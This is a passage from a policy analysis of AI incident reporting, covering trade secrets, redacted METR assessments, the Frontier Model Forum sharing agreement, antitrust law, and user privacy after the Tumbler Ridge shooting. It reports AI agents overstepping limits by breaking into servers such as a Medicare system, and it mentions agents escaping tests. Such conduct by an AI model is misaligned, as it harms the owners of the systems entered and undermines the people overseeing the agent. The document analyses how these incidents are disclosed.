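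The bare fact that an AI agent broke into a server is hard to describe as a trade secret. The cause of the break-in might qualify, because US law can protect "negative" knowledge, such as expensive research showing that a process doesn't work. A developer that spent months discovering that one of its training methods teaches agents to break into servers could claim the finding as a trade secret, although other developers would urgently need to know it.

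### A report, field by field

Suppose OpenAI had written a full technical report on the Medicare intrusion. Each field could have helped a rival, an investigator or both.

| Field | What a rival could learn | What an investigator would lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | That an unreleased model exists, and roughly how far along it is | Which other models may share the fault |
| Training method | Which tasks and rewards the developer uses to improve its agents | Whether training taught the model to get around obstacles |
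| Safeguards | How the developer monitors its agents, and what it leaves unmonitored | Which safeguard failed, or whether anyone had switched it on |
| Prompts | How the developer designs its training and test tasks | Whether the instructions invited the behaviour, and the means to reproduce it |
| Logs | The model's reasoning and use of tools, step by step, which a rival could imitate | The order of events, and any way to check the developer's account |
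| Cause | The result of an expensive investigation, and perhaps a fix | The lesson for other developers |
| Systems entered and data taken | Almost nothing | What the affected organisation has to repair |

The logs are the hardest field to deal with. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the model's raw reasoning from users. A rival can train its own model on such text. But without the logs, an investigator has only the developer's word for what the agent did. (Logs may also contain personal data, which raises separate problems.)

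Reports on AI agents need more of this sensitive detail than reports on simpler systems. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on a security incident involving an agent should record. Because an agent's failure develops over many steps, while a chatbot's may involve only one question and answer, their list includes what the agent read from and wrote to its memory, which tools it used, how much autonomy it had and what it exchanged with other agents. They mainly had attacks on agents in mind, but they suggest that the same description could serve when an agent breaks into someone else's system. They leave the trade-off between recording this detail and protecting intellectual property as an open research problem.

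### The argument for withholding

A developer could defend its secrecy like this:

1. A report is useful only if it contains technical detail.
2. That detail has commercial value because competitors don't have it.
3. Whoever receives the report may leak the detail or use it to compete.

The developer is therefore justified in withholding the report.

The first premise holds for some recipients but not others. Services Australia needed to know which web page the agent had got in through, when, and which credentials it had taken. None of that depends on how OpenAI trained the model. Another developer would need more detail, but perhaps not much. It could search its own logs and design a test if it were warned that agents trained on research questions may run commands on public servers when they can't find published data.

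Lawmakers have also disagreed about how much detail a report needs. SB 53 requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies as reportable, a "short and plain" description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The EU code of practice also requires a root-cause analysis that covers the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed.

One compromise is to give different recipients different amounts of detail. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) describes a three-tier scheme of this kind for safety tests on biological risks, where full publication could help someone build a weapon. An incident report could have a public warning, a technical summary for other developers and a complete record for an investigator.

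Sharing only the conclusion doesn't work for every lesson. If the fault lies in the formula that rewards a model during training, the developer can't explain what to avoid without revealing the formula. Recipients also can't judge from the conclusion alone whether the developer identified the right cause.

Whether the second premise holds depends on the information and can change over time. An unreleased model's existence stops being a secret when it launches, and rivals may already have found the same fault. Some details, such as a gap in the safeguards, are dangerous mainly because attackers could use them. This is a good reason not to publish them, but a weak reason to withhold them from another developer's security team.

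The evidence for the third premise includes the CERT documents that a hacker intercepted and posted. The experts whom Pustozerova and colleagues consulted warned that reports could leak data and that attackers might target the reporting system. A database holding logs from every leading developer would be a valuable target. Misuse by a rival is harder to prevent than a leak, because an engineer who has read how a competitor solved a problem can't forget it. However, developers already run that risk whenever an employee leaves for a competitor.

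Even if all three premises are true, they justify only removing particular fields for particular recipients. To justify withholding the whole report, the developer would also have to show that its loss from sharing outweighs the harm the report could prevent. The developer is a poor judge of that, since it bears the whole loss and often little of the harm.

### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

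A recent assessment of Anthropic shows how much a developer may remove from a report whose subject is close to its main trade secrets. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It saw internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and gave the company a full report of about 100 pages, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

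Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It let METR share its highest-level conclusions freely but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In return, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the secret information.

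Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the details were redacted because they were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR said the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than was ideal.

McCandlish's second reason has nothing to do with profit. It is a sound argument against publishing the evidence if faster AI research is dangerous, but a much weaker one against showing it to a government agency that builds no models. Both reasons support removing the same passages, so a reader can't tell how much Anthropic removed for safety and how much for business.

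Anthropic gave METR the private version of a risk report whose public version had come out in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. It also concluded, with the help of other internal data, that the public report understated the acceleration. Someone with only the public report could not have reached that conclusion with the same confidence.

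Redactions have done less harm in other reports. METR (2025) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, and found the redactions justified on balance. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where the report noted otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions.

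The November assessment was about what makes Anthropic's research faster, which is probably some of the company's most valuable knowledge. An incident report seldom needs that information. It would have to explain why an agent entered a server, and perhaps only part of that explanation would involve the company's best methods.

Secrecy can also influence how investigators write a report, before anything is redacted. At OpenAI's invitation, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, investigated the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report. The two groups stood by their findings but said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outside investigators after serious incidents had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

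Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that in early October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators working inside their offices could publish. The companies feared that evaluators might carry secrets to rivals. One idea was to have employees watch the evaluators work, and another was to stop evaluators from working at two developers at once. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

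On 15 October, Anthropic announced narrower terms for six METR staff with employee-level access. Under these terms, METR can publish assessments of risks and incidents without prior approval, and Anthropic can redact only limited categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture (CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*). McCandlish described the November assessment as separate from that arrangement. A list of permitted redactions is a better model for incident reports than a right to remove anything non-public, because the developer must fit each deletion into a category.

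### Confidentiality in the EU and California

Incident reporting laws protect trade secrets to some extent. Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission, national regulators and anyone else who applies the act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. Article 55 extends this protection to the reports that developers of the most capable general-purpose models send to the AI Office. Under Article 78, authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary for their work, and must secure it and delete it when they no longer need it.

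Article 78's protection has an exception for disclosures that EU trade secrets law permits, for instance when someone reveals wrongdoing to protect the public interest. EU citizens and residents can also ask the Commission for its documents. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

California's SB 53 has separate rules for the documents a developer publishes and the incident reports it files. A developer may redact published documents, such as its safety framework, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual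 summary that combines and anonymises information from these reports and omits anything that would compromise trade secrets.

The exemption stops journalists and competitors from getting the report with a records request. It also means other developers may wait up to a year for the lessons from an incident, and then receive them without the details they need to act on them.

### When a regulator passes a report abroad

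A confidentiality rule binds the officials of the government that made it. Once that government shares a report with another, the report's protection depends on the recipient's law and any agreement between the two governments.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if the two sides have an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Without such an arrangement, the Commission could still send a warning with the trade secrets removed.

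California's law allows the state to send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, state agencies and the federal government, after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets, but it doesn't list foreign governments. If a server in Australia were at risk, the most obvious way to get a report to the Australian government would be through the federal government. The state's exemption from public-records requests would not bind a federal agency, but federal law has its own exemption for trade secrets and makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose them without authority.

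Australia's freedom of information law also exempts trade secrets and information that a foreign government sends in confidence. But a report can become public in other ways, as emails about the Medicare breach did when a minister tabled them in parliament. A developer whose report reaches another country has to consider what that country's parliament and courts can demand, as well as whether its regulator will keep the report confidential.

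A developer that reports an incident to a government may never learn where the report went. The government could reassure developers by promising to ask them before sending their trade secrets abroad and, if the danger is urgent, to send a version without the secrets immediately. The affected country would then have the information it needs to protect its systems while lawyers discussed whether to share the trade secrets.

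### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's six members signed a voluntary agreement that lets them share safety information directly with one another. The Forum spent about a year working with the companies' experts and lawyers to define the agreement's scope and legal protections, according to its announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

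The agreement covers three categories of information:

- **Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws** in frontier models, such as jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from.
- **Threats**, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or manipulate them, including who may be behind them and how they operate.
- **Capabilities of concern**, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

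In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published the nine purposes for which recipients may use what they learn: threat detection and security, safe development of models, incident response, model evaluations, safeguards, safety research, internal safety guidance, monitoring systems, and checks for vulnerabilities in their own systems. They may not use it simply to build a better product.

This restriction partly addresses the fear that rivals will exploit a report, but it is difficult to enforce because the permitted uses overlap with ordinary product development. For example, a company may use the information to generate training data that closes a known safety gap. If the same data also makes its model more useful to customers, outsiders could not easily show that the company had broken the rule.

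In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that its members had shared material including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It said this had supported members' efforts to make their models safer, and had helped the Forum develop guidance and test data on prompts with both harmless and dangerous uses in biology and cybersecurity. In *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Forum also announced plans for a trial with other frontier companies. It has since said it is exploring exchanges with governments.

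These results are hard to assess. The Forum's updates don't include the text of the agreement, the total number of items shared, the number from each member, or an example of a fault that one company fixed because another had warned it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether all six contribute or a few supply most of the items. Some outside reporting supports the claim that sharing takes place. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exchanging information through the Forum, as the International Center for Law & Economics, a US research group, noted in comments to regulators.

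The categories also don't fully fit incidents. The Medicare intrusion would arguably count as evidence of a capability of concern, since a model acted autonomously and broke into a server. But the agreement covers flaws, threats and capabilities rather than events, so OpenAI could have described the capability without mentioning Australia. The agreement also doesn't create a channel for informing the organisation whose server an agent has entered.

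### When competition law forbids sharing

The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements ensure compliance with antitrust (competition) law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and coordinated practices that restrict competition. Both allow some exchanges between rivals. The legal risk comes from sharing information that helps companies coordinate instead of competing, such as future prices, output, costs, customers or plans.

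In a recent case, the US government alleged that Agri Stats, a firm that collected data from US meat producers, circulated sensitive information that helped the producers raise prices and cut output. The American Action Forum, a US think tank, cites the settlement as a sign that companies need clearer guidance on exchanging information.

In 2009 the EU's highest court held, in a case about Dutch mobile phone operators, that a single meeting at which competitors exchange information may be enough to break EU competition law. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission said that other parts of the companies' technical cooperation, such as a standard tank filler neck, raised no concern.

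By the same logic, AI developers could tell one another how their agents had escaped from a test, and might jointly design a better test. But they could not safely agree to forgo a more expensive monitoring system. An account of a past failure carries little risk if it leaves out commercial plans. The risk increases when a report includes the name of an unreleased model, the identities of customers or the expected length of a launch delay. A developer's competition lawyers would therefore want to remove much of what the developer would remove to protect its trade secrets.

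US authorities have approved similar exchanges before. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Their statement covered technical material such as signs of an attack and defensive measures, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. A year later, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act exempted such exchanges from antitrust law. The exemption will lapse with the rest of the act unless Congress renews it.

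The EU encourages organisations to share security information but does not exempt them from competition law. Its NIS2 cybersecurity directive requires member states to let organisations voluntarily exchange information on threats, vulnerabilities and near misses. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) lets financial firms share information on cyber threats, but they must respect competition guidelines. Lawmakers wrote neither provision with frontier AI developers in mind. A developer can defend an exchange that restricts competition if it brings benefits that consumers share, goes no further than necessary and leaves real competition in place. But the developer has to judge for itself whether the exchange meets these conditions, and may later have to prove that it does.

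### Do developers need an exemption?

Developers disagree about whether they need an antitrust waiver to discuss safety with each other. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the US government would have to issue "a narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver (The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

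The disagreement arises partly because people are discussing different activities. Telling a rival how an agent got into a server doesn't restrict anyone's output. Amodei, however, wanted rivals to coordinate a slower pace of development. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat this as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing legal protections cover it only partly. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a debate published in November, was also about slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities.

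Current and former antitrust enforcers from both parties doubt that companies need an exemption for safety work. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety and security. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson was more hostile, saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, because the combination could protect them from new competitors.

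However, a speech is not a legal guarantee. The two US agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and did not seek views on new ones until February 2026, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. They have also withdrawn a 1993 policy that described which exchanges of information they would normally not challenge. Even if the agencies take no action, private claimants can sue under US antitrust law for three times their losses.

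Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of investigation may deter developers from cooperating even when cooperation is clearly beneficial. One piece of evidence is that OpenAI and Anthropic tested only models they had already released in their 2025 joint safety evaluation. An analysis in Lawfare suggested that antitrust concerns may limit work on unreleased models. Protecting trade secrets would explain the choice equally well, since neither company would want a rival to study its next product. An exchange restricted to released models would have missed the Medicare intrusion.

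Developers could reduce the uncertainty without a new law by using the Justice Department's business review procedure, in which companies describe a planned arrangement and the department says whether it intends to challenge it. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, also argues that policymakers already have the tools they need. A proposal to share only information about past incidents, without release dates or customer names, would closely resemble the exchanges that the agencies approved in 2014.

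Congress may go further. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrow exemption from competition law for sharing information on loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. By September 2026 the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which cites Bloomberg. The exemption for loss of control would cover many of the year's incidents involving AI agents. Developers would have one less legal reason to withhold these incidents from rivals, but they could still do so to protect their trade secrets.

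## The privacy of users

A developer can choose to disclose its own trade secrets, but much of the evidence about an incident concerns other people. Conversations with a chatbot, files that an agent opened and logs of its actions can reveal what a user asked for and who was harmed. Privacy law restricts what a developer may do with this information. A developer that would rather stay silent can also cite the law as a respectable reason for not sharing a report.

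### Personal data in incident evidence

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information about an identified or identifiable living person. Pustozerova and colleagues want investigators to have records including all messages between the user and the agent, the model's reasoning, everything the agent read or changed, its login tokens, and the chain of instructions back to whoever started the task. Many of these records fit the GDPR's definition. If an agent that manages an employee's email sends a confidential file to the wrong customer, the records could contain the employee's inbox, the customer's address and the file.

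Some incidents involve much less personal data. In the Medicare case OpenAI had set the task itself, so the logs contained no customer's conversation.

A developer may keep user logs in case something goes wrong, give them to an authority, or send them to another country. Keeping logs affects everyone who uses the product, almost none of whom will ever be involved in an incident. Giving a log to an authority affects only the people in it, but the effect can be severe, for instance if the police come to their home. Sending it abroad may leave them with weaker legal protection, or none they can realistically use.

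Regulators want companies to keep some logs and delete others. Once the EU's postponed rules for high-risk systems apply, companies will have to keep those systems' logs for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that six months may be too short if an attacker corrupts an agent gradually. But the GDPR requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need. In May 2026 four Canadian privacy regulators found that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without rules for deleting data, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI violated Canadian privacy laws, federal and provincial watchdogs say*. OpenAI promised a formal retention policy.

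A company can partly reconcile these demands by deleting ordinary conversations on schedule and keeping the ones it has flagged, but this doesn't help with incidents nobody has noticed yet.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five children and a staff member at the local secondary school before taking her own life. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier and had not told the police, DW reported.

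O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, described how the company had handled the account in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. In June 2025 an automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who considered whether it broke OpenAI's rules and whether to refer it to the police. The company banned the account but did not contact the police because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold at the time.

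About a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to alert the authorities, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Fortune (2026). British Columbia has sued OpenAI in California, alleging that the review team recommended telling the RCMP, Canada's national police, and that the company's leaders refused. Weichel (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that no court has tested that allegation.

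OpenAI has cited the privacy of its users to defend its caution. It also told the Globe and Mail that referring people to police too often could cause a young person "distress" if officers arrived unannounced, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a post by Edelson, a US law firm critical of the company. In a letter, O'Leary presented the decision not to report as an application of OpenAI's own threshold and did not claim that the law had prevented a report.

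The public still doesn't know what the attacker wrote or how ChatGPT replied, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's staff misapplied the threshold or the threshold was too high. O'Leary wrote in her letter that OpenAI would refer the same account under its new criteria, which suggests that the threshold was too high.

Banning the account also left OpenAI with less information about a person it had considered dangerous enough to ban. She opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

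### What OpenAI and Canada changed

OpenAI now considers referring a user to police if there may be a risk of imminent violence, even when the user hasn't mentioned a target, a weapon or a time. Mental health and behavioural experts help it assess difficult cases. The company also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun working with outside experts on its criteria "several months ago", so some of the changes probably came before the shooting. If so, OpenAI doesn't seem to have applied them to accounts it had already banned. Solomon addressed this gap in March, when he asked the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).

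The government also proposed a law, the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), which would require a new Digital Safety Commission to issue guidelines on when operators of large chatbot and social media services "should notify" the RCMP. The guidelines would cover content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This threshold is lower than OpenAI's in 2025 because it doesn't require planning or an imminent attack. Operators would also have to tell the commission what criteria they use and how many times they have notified the police.

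The word "should" leaves the decision to the company. However, the bill lets the government make binding regulations for cases where a chatbot user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and the regulations could conceivably include a duty to notify.

None of this is law yet. According to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), on 5 December the committee examining the bill had one day of public testimony left and would consider amendments in the new year. The bill must then pass the House of Commons and the Senate.

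### Should developers report users to the police?

The case for disclosure has three premises:

1. The developer knows about a danger that others can't see.
2. The police could act on a warning.
3. A police inquiry does far less harm to the user than an attack would do to its victims.

The developer should therefore tell the police, even without the user's consent.

British Columbia relies on the second premise when it argues in its lawsuit that one phone call "could have prevented the tragedy". That may be true, but the call would have come about eight months before the attack. Whether the police could have done anything useful depends on what was in the conversations and what they already knew about her.

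The third premise compares one user with one attack, but a reporting rule applies to everyone the company flags. Suppose a chatbot company flags 10,000 users a year for violent conversations, and ten of them will later attack someone. With a strict threshold, the company refers four of the attackers and about 50 other users (0.5%). With a looser threshold, it refers nine of the attackers and about 500 other users (5%).

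| Threshold | Attackers referred | Other users referred | Share of referrals that concern an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 4 | 50 | 7% |
| Loose | 9 | 500 | 2% |

The looser threshold identifies five more attackers but also leads to 450 more mistaken referrals, or 90 for each additional attacker. These figures are invented, and no company has published real ones. Many people would accept 90 unnecessary phone calls to prevent a school shooting but might not accept 90 visits by armed police to teenagers who had been writing horror stories. The right threshold therefore depends partly on how the police respond.

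Another objection is that a duty to report leads to surveillance. In *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, Geist (2026) compared chatbot conversations to private messages because normally only the user and the provider see them. An earlier Canadian bill exempted private messages and did not generally require companies to search for harmful content. Geist argued that finding dangerous chatbot users would almost inevitably mean analysing private conversations. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, he said that people would be reluctant to have Google monitor emails and report on them.

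This objection is strong against a duty to search but weaker against a duty to report what a company has already found. OpenAI had chosen to monitor conversations, and its staff had read the flagged material, so telling the police would have required no additional monitoring. Bill C-34 follows this distinction, since it would not generally require operators to look for harmful content. But its exemption for private messages covers only social media and other online services, not conversations with chatbots.

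Fear of penalties could still encourage monitoring. The Epoch Times opinion article *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argued that companies facing unclear obligations and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue would monitor more conversations and disclose more to the police. As the bill stands, it is not clear that a company would face that penalty for choosing not to follow a guideline on notification. A cautious company might report anyway, because it would be blamed for a missed attack, while its users would suffer most of the harm from mistaken referrals.

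Users who expect a chatbot to report them may also stop confiding in it. They would then miss out on a less intrusive measure in the same bill, which would require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. This measure doesn't require anyone to tell the police, but it relies on the user accepting help.

Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, said that "appropriate thresholds" could allow the country to protect people from imminent harm while respecting their privacy, according to Global News. The case for a duty to report is strongest when trained reviewers have read the conversation and concluded that someone's life is at risk. Reporting every user an automated filter flags would be much harder to justify.

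### What privacy law permits

Privacy laws in the EU, the United States and Canada all allow some disclosure without the user's consent.

| Law | Main grounds for disclosing incident evidence | Important limit |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | A duty under EU or national law; protecting someone's life; a legitimate interest that the person's rights don't outweigh | Health data needs a further justification |
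| US Stored Communications Act | A good-faith belief that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay | Covers disclosure to US authorities |
| Canada's federal privacy law, PIPEDA | The recipient needs the information because of an emergency that threatens life, health or security | The company must promptly inform the person in writing |

A developer that must report an incident under the EU AI Act can use that legal duty as its ground under the GDPR for sharing any personal data the report needs. A duty under a non-EU law such as California's SB 53 doesn't qualify, so the developer would need another ground. Under the GDPR's preamble, a company has a legitimate interest in telling the authorities about possible crimes or threats to public security. But conversations about suicide or mental illness contain health data, and a legitimate interest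 alone isn't enough to justify sharing it.

The EU's Digital Services Act also requires some warnings. A company that hosts users' content must promptly tell the authorities if it learns something that makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. Lawyers disagree about which chatbots count as hosting services.

A company that sends personal data out of the EU needs a legal basis for the transfer as well as for the disclosure. The simplest is a decision by the European Commission that the recipient's country protects data adequately. Another is a set of safeguards, such as a contract with standard terms. Without either, the company has to rely on one of a few exceptions.

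These rules can make it awkward for a European developer to warn the RCMP about a user. The Commission has recognised Canada's data protection only for organisations that PIPEDA covers, and the RCMP isn't one of them. The exception for saving lives applies only when the person whose data would be sent cannot consent, so it doesn't fit a user who could consent but would refuse. The developer would probably have to rely on an exception for important reasons of public interest, which can justify an urgent warning about one person but not a regular supply of chat logs to a foreign agency. A demand from a foreign court or regulator does not by itself justify a transfer.

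US law has a similar gap. The Stored Communications Act lets a provider give the contents of messages to a "governmental entity" in an emergency, but defines that term as a federal, state or local body in the United States. A warning sent directly from OpenAI to the RCMP would not clearly qualify, although OpenAI could have called the FBI, which could have passed the warning on. The act may not apply to chatbots at all. Congress wrote it in 1986 for companies that carry or store other people's messages. The recipient of a message is free to disclose it, and a chatbot company could argue that it is the recipient.

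Canada's privacy law, PIPEDA, allows disclosure in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security, according to the text reproduced by Proteus Cyber. If OpenAI's reviewers had concluded in June 2025 that an attack was imminent, privacy law would not have stopped them from calling the police. If they believed there was no imminent danger, it is less clear that there was an "emergency". PIPEDA also lets a company go to the authorities if it has reasonable grounds to believe that someone is about to commit a crime.

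Both exceptions seem to require more than Bill C-34's "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk. A company that followed the proposed guidelines might therefore notify the police in cases where PIPEDA doesn't clearly allow it. Parliament could solve this by adding a matching exception.

Canada is also considering giving the police easier access to user data. Bill C-22, introduced in March 2026, would let them obtain subscribers' details on reasonable suspicion, and the government could require service providers to retain metadata, according to JCCF (2026), a report from a Canadian civil liberties group. The bill would help the police identify the person behind an account once they knew about the account, but OpenAI would still have had to decide whether to tell them about it.

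### When privacy is an excuse

Privacy law is a real obstacle when a report needs the contents of private conversations and nobody is in immediate danger. Suppose a European developer finds that its model has been reinforcing users' delusions, and wants to send the full conversations to rivals in the United States. The conversations would contain health data, the users have not agreed to the transfer, and no emergency justifies it. A summary might be lawful, but the other companies would learn less from it.

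Privacy law is a poor excuse for withholding a report when the recipient can act without personal data. A timely warning would not have exposed any user in the Medicare case or in the Philadelphia case, where the police already had the text of the false tip.

OpenAI's dispute with British Columbia's privacy commissioner is harder to judge. In February 2026 the commissioner asked OpenAI for its policies and practices and for details of its applications' interactions with the attacker. OpenAI didn't comply, so the commissioner opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to produce the information. OpenAI has asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The province's attorney general told Weichel that OpenAI has also refused to give the conversations to the provincial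 government.

Neither report gives OpenAI's reason for refusing. The conversations may mention relatives, classmates or other living people, which would justify removing some passages. The policies should contain no user data, and the authority asking for them enforces the province's privacy law. OpenAI is defending lawsuits in which the conversations and policies could become evidence, so fear of liability would explain its refusal at least as well as concern for users.

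A warning to the police about a dangerous person has to identify that person, but a report on why a company's review process failed usually doesn't. If developers treat the two as the same thing, they can use the difficult privacy questions in police warnings as a reason to avoid reporting their own failures.

### How four details can identify one person

Removing names from a report often isn't enough to protect people's privacy. Suppose an international database of AI incidents includes a report about a hospital in Iceland, where an AI system misread a prescription and a patient received an overdose. The report leaves out the patient's name but includes the fact that they were being treated for alcohol addiction. Someone who knows the patient might recognize them from the other details and learn about the addiction.

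| Detail | Reports that match so far | Broader version | Reports that match so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland | 60 | Nordic countries | 240 |
| Health care | 9 | Health and social care | 45 |
| March 2026 | 3 | First half of 2026 | 20 |
| Overdose | 1 | Physical injury | 6 |

Precise details in a report can let readers work out whom it describes. If a local newspaper has written that a teacher went into intensive care in March after a hospital gave her too much medicine, her neighbours can use those four details to find the only matching report in the database and learn about her addiction. None of the details identifies her alone, and neither the newspaper nor the database links her to the addiction by itself.

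The broader version leaves six reports that could be hers. A database can make this a general rule, often called k-anonymity, by setting a minimum group size. If the minimum is five, it publishes a combination of details only when at least five reports share it. Otherwise, it broadens the categories or withholds the report.

This protection can fail in at least two ways. If all six reports mention addiction, the neighbours learn about hers without knowing which report is hers. Someone could also submit false reports. With a minimum of five, four fake reports of Icelandic overdoses would make the database publish the real one, and whoever wrote the fakes would recognise it. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that companies could use a similar trick to learn about a competitor's incident.

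Even so, they recommend that standard reports avoid narrative text and use categories broad enough to hold several reports each. Free text is hard to anonymise because people can be recognised from what happened to them. The Tumbler Ridge attacker, for example, would be recognisable in any account that mentioned a school shooting in a town of about 2,400 people.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy sets a mathematically guaranteed limit on how much any one person's report can affect what the database publishes. This guarantee does not rely on guesses about what neighbours know.

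Let D and D′ be two versions of the database that are identical except that one includes a particular person's report and the other doesn't. A method of publishing results, M, is differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S),

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller ε protects people better. If ε is 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so including someone's report can make any published result at most 1.65 times as likely.

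A common method is to add a random number to each count before publishing it. With ε at 0.5, the standard formula adds a number between −6 and 6 about 95% of the time. If there are 400 reports of overdoses worldwide, the published figure will probably be between 394 and 406, which is accurate enough for most purposes. If there is one report from Iceland, the published figure might be 4 or −2. This prevents the neighbours from telling whether the teacher's case is in the database, but it also prevents a safety investigator from telling.

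The protection weakens with repetition. If the database publishes the same count every month with new random numbers added, readers can average the published counts and get close to the truth. After a year, the guarantee has weakened from a factor of 1.65 to about 400. The operator therefore has to limit how often it answers questions about the same reports, or add more noise each time.

### What investigators lose

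Each of these measures removes something that Pustozerova and colleagues consider useful for understanding an agent's failure.

| Measure | Information removed | What becomes harder |
|---|---|---|
| Removing names and account details | User and agent identities, login tokens | Finding out whose permissions the agent used, or linking two accounts held by one person |
| Replacing narrative with categories | Messages, the model's reasoning, the exact commands it gave its tools | Reproducing the failure, or finding a malicious instruction hidden in a document |
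| Broadening categories and setting a minimum group size | Exact date, place and type of failure | Connecting the failure to a software update, or noticing the first case of a new kind |
| Differential privacy | Exact counts and all individual reports | Studying any single incident, or detecting a rare one |

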